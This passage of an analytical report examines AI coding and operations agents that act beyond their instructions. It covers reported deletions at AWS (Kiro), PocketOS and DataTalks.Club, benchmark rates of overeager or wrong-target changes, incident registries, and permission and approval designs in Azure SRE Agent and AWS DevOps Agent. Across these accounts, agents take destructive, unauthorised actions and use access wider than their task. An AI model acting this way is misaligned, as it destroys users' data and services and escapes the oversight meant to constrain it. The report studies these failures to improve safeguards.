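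TV4 denied that an agent was responsible, though its explanation changed during the day. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first cited a technical fault and said it knew nothing about AI involvement. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no "independently acting" AI agent was involved, which left open whether an agent had been following someone's instructions. Finally, TV4 announced that its inquiry had found human error at Mastiff "and not AI". Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details of the inquiry private. Because the only sources blaming an agent are anonymous and the inquiry is unpublished, the case should not count as an established deletion by an agent.

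All sides accept that the edited season is gone and that the original footage survived. Lindqvist said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had not worked. The company can edit the season again from the footage, much as Crane could rebuild reservations from payment records, but either takes far more work than restoring a backup.

### Which backups count

A backup protects against an agent's mistake only if the credential that deletes the data cannot also delete the backup. The agent at DataTalks.Club deleted a database and the agent at PocketOS deleted a volume. Both deletions also removed the backups, though neither agent sent a separate command to delete them. Operators therefore need to check what else disappears when someone deletes the database, the disk or the whole project, as well as which permissions have "backup" in their name.

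| Copy of the data | Could the agent's credential remove it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AWS backups, DataTalks.Club | Yes, by deleting the database | Disappeared with the database |
| AWS's hidden snapshot | No | AWS restored it about a day later |
| Backups on the Railway volume, PocketOS | Yes, by deleting the volume | PocketOS lost access to them |
| Railway's disaster backups | Apparently not | Possibly the source of the recovery |
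| PocketOS's three-month-old backup | Apparently not | Restored first, with three months missing |

Copies outside the agents' reach saved both organisations, but neither Grigorev nor Crane could restore the data himself, and neither knew beforehand that the copy existed. An operator using the exposure formula should treat such a copy as luck and not use it to lower the share of mistakes that cannot be undone. By that rule, the share for a mistake like Grigorev's was close to 100% on the night it happened.

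It is safer to keep backups in a separate cloud account, or with another provider, and to keep that account's credentials off any machine the agent uses. The backup system can then log in to production and copy the data out, so production holds no credentials for the backups. If production has to send the data instead, its credentials should allow it to add new backups but not delete or overwrite old ones. The backups also have to be recent and usable. PocketOS had an old backup that survived the deletion, but the company still faced losing three months of bookings.

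By this standard, Grigorev's repairs are incomplete. His S3 backups no longer depend on the database or on Terraform, so another "terraform destroy" should not delete them. But when he spoke to Rootly, he still ran everything in a single AWS account because he considered a second one too much work for one person. A credential with full control of that account could be used to turn off the deletion protection and then erase the database, the backups and their earlier versions. He acknowledged that an agent should have no access to production, but said he accepts the risk.

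## The AWS outage attributed to the Kiro coding agent

In December 2025, Kiro, a coding agent built by AWS, reportedly deleted part of a live AWS service. Unlike SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, AWS has many engineers and runs its own infrastructure. The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026, relying mostly on anonymous employees. Amazon accepts that the service went down and that an AI tool was involved, but disputes the cause.

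Kiro is a code editor with a built-in agent that Amazon launched in July 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" as the best course, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. It affected Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's two regions, or groups of data centres, in mainland China.

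No account mentions lost data. The agent's plan included rebuilding what it deleted, so the downtime was probably the only harm. Neither side has explained why the rebuilding took so long. AWS wrote a postmortem for internal use only.

The Financial Times also described an earlier incident involving Amazon Q Developer, an AI chatbot that helps engineers write code. Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* reports that three employees linked the tool to an outage of a different system. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the AI agent resolve an issue without stepping in, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The reports do not name the system or describe what Q Developer did to it, so the incident supports few conclusions.

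### Amazon's reply

Amazon responded on its news site on 20 February, attributing the December interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, with no effect on computing, storage, databases or AI services, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon said any developer tool, or an engineer typing commands by hand, could have caused the same problem. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

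Amazon's position on the Q Developer incident shifted. It first said that the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Its news post then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere within Amazon. These statements are compatible, since an incident in another part of the company could occur without affecting any AWS service. Amazon does not deny that an incident took place, only that it was an AWS incident.

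Both sides accept that Cost Explorer failed in one Chinese region in December, that the engineer's permissions were too broad, and that AWS then made peer review mandatory for production access. They disagree about whether AI was a cause. Amazon also calls the interruption "brief", but has not offered a figure to replace the 13 hours. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment, so the most widely quoted detail of the case still rests on anonymous sources.

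Both accounts come from people with a stake in the matter. Amazon sells Kiro to its customers. Several of the employees who spoke to the newspaper were already worried about automation without human oversight. Managers at the time wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week.

### How the agent got an engineer's permissions

AWS controls access through roles, which are named sets of permissions that a person or program takes on for a session. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions, so the tools could delete anything the engineer could. A second person would normally have had to approve the change, but the engineers did not need that approval in either incident.

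AWS told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless the user has configured it otherwise (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). The request goes to the engineer running the agent, who may have switched the requests off or approved the deletion without realising what it would do. Amazon has not said which, but in either case nobody else reviewed the change first.

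A role that is adequate for a careful engineer can be too broad for an agent. Companies often give engineers more permissions than their daily work requires, because an emergency might call for them. They rely on the engineer to know that customers are using the system and to ask a colleague before doing anything drastic. That restraint isn't part of the role, so an agent that takes on the role gets only the permissions. Deleting and recreating an environment is also an ordinary repair in testing, where it may be quicker than finding the fault. It works in production too, but customers have no service until the rebuild finishes.

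Agents also use a role more often than engineers do, so a role can become too dangerous without anyone changing it, even if the agent is as careful as the engineer. In a hypothetical case, an engineer makes 20 production changes a week, an agent makes 1,000, and each wrongly deletes something once in 10,000 changes. The engineer would make that mistake about once in ten years and the agent about five times a year.

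Salomon and colleagues distinguish between what an agent is able to do and its mandate, which is what its task authorises. They propose determining the mandate from the user's instructions, work tickets, company policy and any approved exceptions. This evidence may support an action, contradict it or leave its authorisation unknown, in which case a person should review it. The AWS engineers had allowed "certain changes". Unless their request mentioned rebuilding the environment, authorisation for the deletion was at best unknown, although the role permitted it.

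### User error and AI error

By the Financial Times's account, Cost Explorer went down because a role allowed the deletion, there was no second approver, and the agent chose to delete. All three were necessary for the outage, but Amazon's statement treats user error and AI error as alternatives.

Amazon is right that the same role would have let a careless engineer or a faulty script do the same damage. This is a good reason to fix the role first, since the fix protects against all three. But the role's permissions alone don't show that the agent's involvement was a coincidence. That depends on how often agents and engineers choose such a deletion when given the same task and role. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no error rates for work done with or without them.

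The Decoder questions the "user error" explanation because AWS introduced safeguards only after the outage. This is a weak objection, since companies also add reviews after purely human mistakes. Amazon's phrase "broader permissions than expected" is a bigger problem for its explanation. An engineer who does not know how far a role extends cannot judge what is safe to hand to an agent, so whoever set up the role is partly responsible. Here that was Amazon, which also employed the engineer and made the agent.

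### What would have prevented the deletion

With a separate identity for the agent, AWS could have restricted it without restricting the engineer, and AWS's logs would have distinguished the agent's actions from the engineer's. Amazon could have used those logs to publicly confirm or refute the claim about Kiro. When both act under one role, an investigator may need other evidence to tell which of them sent a command. A separate identity alone would not have stopped the agent, because with the same permissions it could have deleted the same things.

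A role with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion. An agent sent to repair a system needs permission to make some changes, but its role could let it restart servers and alter settings without letting it delete an environment. The agent would then have to ask for help in the rare case where a rebuild is the right repair. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, went further and told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all.

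*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent with a very narrow role, which a team at Amazon now uses to investigate alarms for the service behind Kiro itself. The agent has read-only access to the AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. One night it posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after an alarm, and the engineer on call decided what to do. An agent with that access could not have deleted or repaired Cost Explorer. Somarouthu was writing for the blog of a product that Amazon sells, so the post is better evidence of how the team set up the agent than of how well it works.

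AWS had skipped a two-person rule, a safeguard under which a change takes effect only after a second authorised person approves it. An engineer approving an agent's proposal does not satisfy this rule, because only one person has looked at the change. A colleague who saw "delete and recreate" next to the name of a production system would have had a good chance of stopping the change.

AWS has since adopted what Amazon describes as "mandatory peer review for production access", but Amazon's statement does not make clear whether the reviewer approves each change or only the engineer's access. If the reviewer approves each change, a deletion needs a second person's consent. If the reviewer approves only access, an agent working in the engineer's session can still delete something that neither person had in mind.

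Reviewers also have to keep up with the agents. SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool, surveyed 1,100 developers and found that 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project's history. The survey concerned code rather than commands in production, and the company profits from such worries. Still, if people skip checks on work they distrust, a second approver may easily skip them on work a colleague has already accepted.

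### Harmless deletions that leave no record

AWS learned from the outage that the role was too broad. Salomon and colleagues describe two DROP TABLE commands that agents ran against scratch tables in production, but these did no damage. The commands appeared in the database's logs and may have set off alerts, since they look destructive. The company did not class them as security incidents because the developers had authorised the work and no harm resulted.

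Salomon and colleagues argue that a dangerous arrangement stays in place when somebody reviews an alert, finds the command harmless and closes the case. The agent keeps its production credential, and the approvals stay off. Its next task may lead to a different command, which a rule written to detect DROP TABLE will miss. They propose keeping a record of the arrangement itself, which they call an agentic posture vulnerability. The record lists the agents, credentials and systems involved, the date someone first noticed the problem, and a person responsible for it. It stays open until the company narrows the agent's authority, adds a control or formally accepts the risk.

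For the DROP TABLE case, they recommend read-only access by default and temporary write access, much as Jarmak does. They also recommend fresh authorisation before any command that alters a table's structure. Someone would have to test every affected developer's setup before closing the record.

The commands can be considered near misses even though the agents did what the developers wanted, because the same setup would have let them drop a critical table. An alert closed as harmless does not record that risk. Whether the proposed record works better than ordinary alerts is unknown. Salomon and colleagues, who work for Bluebear Security, a developer of security technology for coding agents, present this as a hypothesis to test.

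Amazon says it reviews incidents even when customers notice nothing. This is better than what the company in the anonymous case did, but the reviews still start only after an incident. A role with overly broad permissions may go unexamined for years if every action taken under it happens to be harmless. The same gap weakens Amazon's remark that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, because a count of outages would omit every wrong deletion of something disposable.

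### The engineering review of March 2026

In early March a series of outages hit Amazon's retail website, which is a separate business from AWS. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in one week. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. Amazon blamed it on a code deployment. On 10 March Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology, devoted part of a weekly operations meeting to the outages.

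A document prepared for the meeting originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, and according to Fortune, CNBC also viewed internal documents with the original wording. Amazon may have wanted to hide the role of AI, or someone may have checked the incidents and found the claim wrong. It is impossible to tell which from the documents without the incident reports behind them.

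Amazon said in a second public correction that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates this correction to 11 March. According to Amazon, an engineer in that incident followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, but added that its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

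If that account is right, the tool contributed to an outage without needing write access. It gave advice, and an engineer acted on it using their own permissions. Read-only access and human approval, the two safeguards that would have helped most with Kiro, were both effectively present, but there was no limit on how much of the site one engineer's mistake could affect. A second reviewer would have helped only by noticing that the advice was wrong, perhaps by knowing that the wiki was out of date.

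Accounts of the new approval rules conflict. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Rogelberg, and in a public correction it also denied any new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Yet Treadwell had written that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site.

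A later report may reconcile the two. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers must document each change to those systems and get two reviews before deploying it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the reset as a temporary measure while Amazon works on longer-term safeguards. Because the rule covers every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI, Amazon could have introduced it and still been accurate in its denial. It is also easier to enforce than a rule specific to AI use, because reviewers don't have to find out whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

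## How often agents act beyond their instructions

The incidents at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and AWS show how far an agent can exceed its instructions, but not how often agents do so, because nobody has counted the similar tasks that ended without harm. Researchers have therefore given agents staged tasks, recorded the changes the agents made, and counted the runs in which they went too far. The rates published in 2026 range from 0.2% to 68%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers chose the tasks and what they counted as going too far.

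### Vague instructions for operations work

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do with harmless but vague requests. Its 69 tasks come from the everyday work of running software, such as deleting an old branch (a separate line of work on the same code), rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task simplifies a real operation and draws on a documented incident, a published vulnerability or the known behaviour of a tool.

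For each task, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction and derived 31 other versions by swapping phrases, which gave 2,208 prompts in all. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether they place the work on a contained system or a shared or production one. The files, tools and correct action stay the same.

An invented version of the branch task shows how the scoring works. A repository has three leftover branches, and the user wants to delete only "test-login". The explicit instruction names that branch, while a vaguer one asks the agent to delete "the old one", which could mean any of the three. A script compares the repository before and after the run. If the agent deleted test-login and nothing else, the run is a safe success. If it deleted another branch instead, it hit the wrong target. If it deleted all three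 with one command, it also exceeded the scope of the task. An agent that asks which branch the user means commits no violation but isn't credited with a success.

The researchers tested five combinations of a model and an agent program, the software that gives the model its tools. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode, then Haiku in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex program. Every run was in an isolated container with approval requests switched off.

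Agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, but the range over all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%, because the agents often stopped without changing anything. Which agent ranks worst depends on the measure. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate over all runs because it acted in 83% of them. When it acted, it was no more likely to cross a boundary than Haiku in Claude Code, which acted in about half of its runs.

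Vague references to the target reduced safe successes the most. When the instruction identified a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe successes. With the vaguest references, the share fell to 8.6%, and agents changed the wrong object in 75.1% of those runs. Vague wording about the action had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%.

Placing the work on a shared or production system made almost no difference. Agents acted in 64.0% of those runs, compared with 65.5% on contained systems, and were just as likely to get it wrong. This may be because only the wording changed, so an agent that looked around would have found the same small test environment in both cases.

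The kind of system mattered more. Agents exceeded the scope in 16.0% of runs on release pipelines but in 59.8% on deployment and traffic control, where one setting can affect much more than the named target. The rate was 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, but this figure is less certain because the paper lists seven tasks in that group and counts only three in its discussion of limitations.

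### What reduced the violations

Naming the exact target was the only change in the experiment that greatly reduced violations. Ji and colleagues also recommend choosing an agent program with a built-in way to ask the user questions. The model Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in the Codex program, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. It crossed a boundary about as often in both, in 32.6% of runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode, so these figures do not show that the questions prevented violations. It also succeeded safely less often in Codex, in 15.5% of runs against 25.3%. The extra questions may mostly have replaced actions that the model would have got right.

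The researchers suggest further remedies, such as training models to hesitate before irreversible actions and having the operating system intercept destructive commands. They did not test either.

The headline rate depends heavily on the mix of prompts, three quarters of which do not fully specify the target. If nine in ten of the runs in which an agent acted had begun with a prompt that specified a unique target, and the rest with the vaguest kind of prompt about the target, the pooled results would imply violations in about 38% of those runs instead of about 57%. Even 38% may be too high for ordinary work, because many of the prompts with a unique target were vague about the action.

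### A clean-up that deletes the only copy of a password

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a wider range of everyday coding work. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are project files (README.md and notes.txt) and two are rubbish (scratch.tmp and .DS_Store). The fifth, .env.old, also looks like rubbish, but it holds the only copy of the production database's address and an access key.

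A cautious agent would delete the two rubbish files and ask about the other three. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five. It would have passed an ordinary test of ability because the rubbish was gone, but the researchers' script counted the run as overeager, partly because .env.old was missing at the end. Three of the four agent programs tested deleted that file.

The benchmark has 500 such scenarios. Each has a list of traps, which are changes or sensitive reads that the request does not authorise, and a run is overeager if it sets off any of them. The researchers included a scenario only if a scripted careful agent set off fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. Over about 7,500 runs, with four agent programs and six models, the average rate of overeager runs was 10.8%. A person who rechecked 50 runs confirmed 76% of the overeager verdicts in that sample, and all the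 false alarms came from one type of scenario. The true rate is therefore probably somewhat lower than 10.8%.

The agent program had a large effect on overeager behavior. Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which pauses for confirmation before continuing.

An explicit statement of scope in the prompt also made agents less likely to overstep, though it doesn't restrict their access as permissions do. On a set of 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, removing that statement raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6 and from zero to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. The size of the benefit is uncertain. In the main benchmark, which also varied other features of the scenarios, the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Results on the smaller set were also unstable. Repeating part of it with a different random seed changed one model's rate from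 21.1% to 6.6%.

### Why SNARE found twice as much

Much of the same team then built SNARE, a system that searches for situations in which agents overreach. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. On the 12 combinations of agent program and model that both studies covered, the average rate was 22.07% in SNARE and 9.76% in the earlier benchmark.

Part of the difference comes from task selection. The earlier benchmark gave every agent the same scenarios. SNARE tests for each kind of overreach a minimum number of times, then runs more of the kinds of scenario in which that agent has already overreached. It also adds pressure, such as the line "ASAP, demo in 5 minutes" or a bait file containing a key. Another added line, "Feel free to clean up anything else", arguably authorises some of the behaviour that then counts against the agent.

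SNARE's scoring is also stricter. It keeps the traps but also counts any run that adds or removes a file unasked, even if the user would have been happy with the change. This probably explains most of the reversal for OpenHands, which had the lowest rates in the earlier benchmark (0.2% to 4.5%) and the highest in SNARE (22.6% to 57.2%). An agent program that habitually leaves a working file behind would score badly under the new rule even if it were otherwise careful.

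The studies also used some different models. SNARE tested GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2, while the earlier study tested GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7. Both tested Sonnet 4.6, whose rate in Claude Code fell from 27.7% in the earlier study to 19.6% in SNARE, although rates generally rose. Both studies found that the agent program affected the rate more than the model did, but each found a different program safest.

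In *SNARE*, Qu and colleagues call their result an elicitation rate. It measures how often their system can provoke overreach, not how often overreach happens in normal use.

### Rebuilding real incidents

Another way to choose tasks is to recreate reported incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to build 108 offline tests from 96 incidents. Each test has a matched control that lacks only the cause blamed in the report. Five recent models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with that cause present, and in at most 1% without it.

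In the version based on the Replit incident, an agent has to fix a bug during a code freeze, and the project's automatic tests use the production database. Models erased production records in about half of these runs, but in none of the 15 control runs, where the tests use a temporary database. This is good evidence that sharing a database with the live application is dangerous. The scenario differs from the original incident in how the data was lost. The agents erased it by running tests, whereas Replit's agent reported running a command that changes the database's structure.

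Wang and colleagues also tried adding a warning after each tool output. With Sonnet 4.6, harm fell to 2% when the warning named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would drop the production database. A note of equal length that did not mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98% for the five models. Those figures are far above the overall rates, so the researchers presumably tried the warnings on cases that usually ended badly. Such a specific warning requires someone to know about the hazard beforehand, and an operator who knows that the tests use the production database can run them on a different database instead.

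| Test | Tasks | What counts | Rate, by agent or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 69 operations tasks, mostly with vague targets | Wrong target or too broad an action | 27.0–46.3% of all runs |
| Qu and colleagues, *Overeager Coding Agents* | 500 coding scenarios | A listed trap | 0.2–27.7% |
| Qu and colleagues, *SNARE* | Coding scenarios steered towards overreach | A listed trap, or any file added or removed unasked | 4.8–57.2% |
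| Wang and colleagues | 108 rebuilt incidents | The harm described in the report | 18–33% |

### Approval prompts and auto mode

Ji and colleagues ran their agents without approval requests, and *Overeager Coding Agents* also tested agents with permission checks off. Both studies therefore measured how often agents commit violations when nobody reviews their actions first. With the checks on, a reviewer might have stopped some of those violations.

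It is hard to say how often agents act beyond their instructions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which Ji and colleagues cite as a sign of pressure to reduce human review. Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, makes some of these decisions for the user. The 93% figure does not measure how many approvals were mistakes, because most of the requests may have been fine.

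A classifier that checks an agent's actions can let an overreach through or block work that the user wanted. The second error matters because overreach is probably a small share of all actions. If 10 in every 10,000 actions exceed the instructions, a classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of the others will interrupt legitimate work about 100 times to catch at most 10 overreaches. Its designers may then make it more lenient, which will let more overreaches through.

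### Incident records and the missing denominator

Incident records describe real events, but they can't show how often incidents occur because they don't include the total number of tasks that agents carried out. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry*, covering events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They separate realised harm, in which somebody suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, such as a researcher's proof that an attack would work. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

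Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve actual harm. This share depends mostly on the mix of records in the registry. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of real attacks and of failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 from security disclosures and research demonstrations. Adding more demonstrations would therefore lower the share even if agents were no safer.

The share of records involving realised harm also depends on a few large sources. It is 24% among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, but rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded.

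Comparisons within the registry can mislead in the same way. Realised harm appears in 54% of the records for fully autonomous systems and 8% of those for assistants. Autonomy may make agents much more dangerous, but these figures don't establish that, because 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, which rarely involve harm for any type of system.

None of the 487 records let Kumar and colleagues determine which tools the agent had access to, and they judged the information on reversibility too limited to analyse. The registry therefore cannot show whether narrower permissions or better backups would have limited the damage.

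For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 GitHub issues, which are public problem reports filed by users, about 13 coding models and tools. AI models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary work. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations and 100 involved bypassed authorisation. The researchers rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical in severity.

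The 547 cases are 3.3% of the 16,586 complaints, but this doesn't measure how often agents exceed their instructions across all tasks. The severity ratings are probably skewed toward serious incidents, since few people report minor ones such as a deleted scratch file. Some failures also stay hidden for months. One developer learned only after six months, from a $2,400 bill, that Claude Code had set up an oversized database on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

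Reporting bias affects both collections. Researchers publish attacks that work, and people seldom report a safeguard that held. A company that repairs its own damage can keep quiet, as AWS did about Cost Explorer until employees spoke to a newspaper. Published reports may also contain errors. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against more detailed sources and had to correct 76, usually a number, a date or a model's name. The sources contradicted two other records, including the one about the deleted season of the Swedish reality show.

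Even a perfectly accurate collection of incidents could not show how often they happen. Suppose it held 100 wrongful deletions from one year. Those records would fit a rate of one deletion in 10,000 tasks if victims reported one deletion in ten and agents carried out ten million tasks. They would also fit a rate of one in 100,000 if victims reported one in a hundred and agents carried out a billion tasks. A rise in the number of records could mean that agents were making errors in a larger share of tasks, more people were using them, or journalists were covering more incidents.

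### From a test rate to a number of attempts

The first factor in the exposure formula is the number of wrong actions an agent attempts. To estimate it, an operator needs to know how often a particular kind of situation arises and how often the agent goes wrong in it. The tests measure only the second. As a hypothetical example, if an agent handles 10,000 tasks a year, the target is unclear in 1% of them, and the agent changes the wrong thing in 30% of those, it makes 30 wrong changes a year. If the target were unclear in only 0.1% of tasks, it would make three. The share of unclear tasks varies from one company to another.

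In the tests, agents attempted unauthorised changes often enough, without any attacker, that operators shouldn't assume the rate is close to zero. Specifying exact targets reduces it, and the choice of agent program can change it a great deal. Ji and colleagues found that agents were about as likely to act when the instruction mentioned a production system, so operators have little reason to expect fewer wrong attempts where a mistake would do more harm. That finding comes from only five combinations, four of which used small models (two Haiku and two Codex-5.1-mini), so stronger agents may be more careful.

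The rate of violations in a test is a poor guide to losses. The violations in SNARE include creating unrequested files that could be deleted at no cost, so multiplying its 19.51% by the price of a lost database would greatly overstate the expected loss. Real deployments can also be safer or riskier than the tests. An agent may have old tickets and colleagues' messages that make clear which branch "the old one" refers to, but it may also find forgotten credentials, as the agent at PocketOS did.

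Operators can partly measure the first factor themselves. If an agent's credential covers only what its task needs, the system refuses any attempt to go further and can log the refusal. Dividing the number of refusals by the number of tasks gives a rate for the operator's own agent and work. This rate misses wrong actions that the credential allows, such as deleting the wrong branch in a repository where the agent may delete branches.

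## Agents that repair cloud incidents in commercial use

Kiro, the agent in the disputed AWS outage, was a coding tool. Cloud providers also sell agents built specifically to change production systems when something breaks. Repairing a fault in a running service without waiting for a person is called auto-remediation, and engineers were automating such repairs long before language models.

### From fixed rules to agents

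The simplest repair agent is a rule that pairs a check with an action. A program might request a shop's home page every 30 seconds and restart the web server after three failures in a row. Facebook was using this approach on a large scale by 2011. Its system, FBAR (Facebook Auto-Remediation), ran scripted repairs on servers that failed a check and left technicians the ones it could not fix.

A rule covers only the failures its author thought of. If the home page fails because the database is down, restarting the web server won't help, and the rule may go on to restart every web server the company has. But an engineer can read the rule before it runs and know what it will do.

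Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, places such rules in the middle of a progression. Engineers first typed every command, then started scripts by hand, then let rules start the scripts. Later, machine learning models recommended repairs to people, and now agents choose and carry out repairs themselves. An agent reads logs, measurements and recent changes, diagnoses the problem, picks a repair and checks the result. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* explains that the same symptom might lead its agent to restart a service in one case and add capacity in another. Nobody can review such a decision in advance, so the safeguards have to work during the incident.

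### Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's repair agent for its cloud service, Azure. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The agent can run almost any command in Azure's command-line tool that its permissions allow. Microsoft blocks commands that delete or remove resources, and all commands to Key Vault, where customers store passwords and keys. The agent also checks for locks and does not modify resources the customer has locked as read-only.

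Azure SRE Agent has its own managed identity, an Azure account that a program can use without a stored password. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two levels of access, which the customer grants over chosen groups of resources. At the Reader level, the default, the agent can view resources and query logs and measurements. The Privileged level also lets it change resources of the types found in those groups. Even at the Reader level, the agent can close alerts and edit monitoring settings across the customer's whole subscription, so it could hide a fault.

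At its Ignite 2026 conference, Microsoft announced an identity for its Azure SRE Agent in Entra, the directory where companies manage their staff's accounts. It also previewed connections to AWS and Google Cloud. The Google connections start with read access, according to Microsoft's page of product announcements, *azure sre agent*.

Whether the agent needs approval to change Azure infrastructure depends on its run mode. In Review mode, it proposes a change and waits for one of its administrators to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and then reports it. In both modes, it sends emails and chat messages without approval unless the customer adds a separate control.

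Microsoft's *Run modes* states that a new agent starts in Review mode, but a new incident response plan, which sets how the agent handles a type of incident, starts in Autonomous mode. The plan's mode takes precedence. However, Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it handle any of them autonomously. The Autonomous default has little effect on an agent with Reader access, which must ask an administrator to lend it permissions for each change. But if a customer grants Privileged access and leaves the plan's mode unchanged, the agent changes production without asking for approval.

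A rule that requires an agent to ask for approval before using a tool may not make it ask. In Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, customers can mark individual tools "allow", "ask" or "deny", but Autonomous mode approves every "ask" automatically. An "allow" rule skips approval even in Review mode, and any user can add one for a single conversation. Only "deny" blocks a tool in both modes, and an administrator's script can override it.

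After a repair, the agent checks whether the fault is gone and records success or failure in a log. Microsoft's pages on repairs, run modes and permissions do not describe any automatic rollback if the repair fails, so customers should plan to reverse a bad change themselves.

Microsoft says it runs more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services, and that they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents and save over 20,000 engineering hours a month. These figures come from the seller and do not include how many repairs failed or made a fault worse.

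### AWS DevOps Agent

Until August 2026, Amazon's DevOps Agent could only investigate incidents and advise on them. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, it starts work when a ticketing or monitoring system reports an incident, or when a person asks. It reads measurements, logs, code changes and deployment history, then gives a probable cause and a plan for fixing it. AWS gives it a read-only role for this work.

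On 25 August 2026, AWS added a feature that lets its agent carry out changes. Takayama (2026) tested it within three days in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, which quotes AWS's documentation at length. The feature is off by default, and to turn it on, a customer registers a second role for changes and then enables agent actions in the settings.

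AWS's ready-made policy for that role permits every operation on every resource, except in a few services that manage accounts, identities and credentials. But the agent never works with all of those permissions. Before making a change, it waits for a person to approve or reject the request. If the person approves and the operation is on a list that AWS maintains, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and the approved resources. Kiro, by contrast, reportedly had all the permissions in its engineer's role for as long as it ran.

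The agent has no autonomous mode for changes. Even with approval, it cannot delete resources or alter the boundaries that cap a role's permissions. It also cannot assign a role to a new server or function, because the new resource could then do things that the agent is not allowed to do.

Takayama tried two repairs on a demonstration system. In one, he had deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent found the cause and proposed restoring the rule, but could not restore it because that operation was not on AWS's list. In the other, servers had lost their route to the internet. The agent asked for approval and added the route, and the application recovered.

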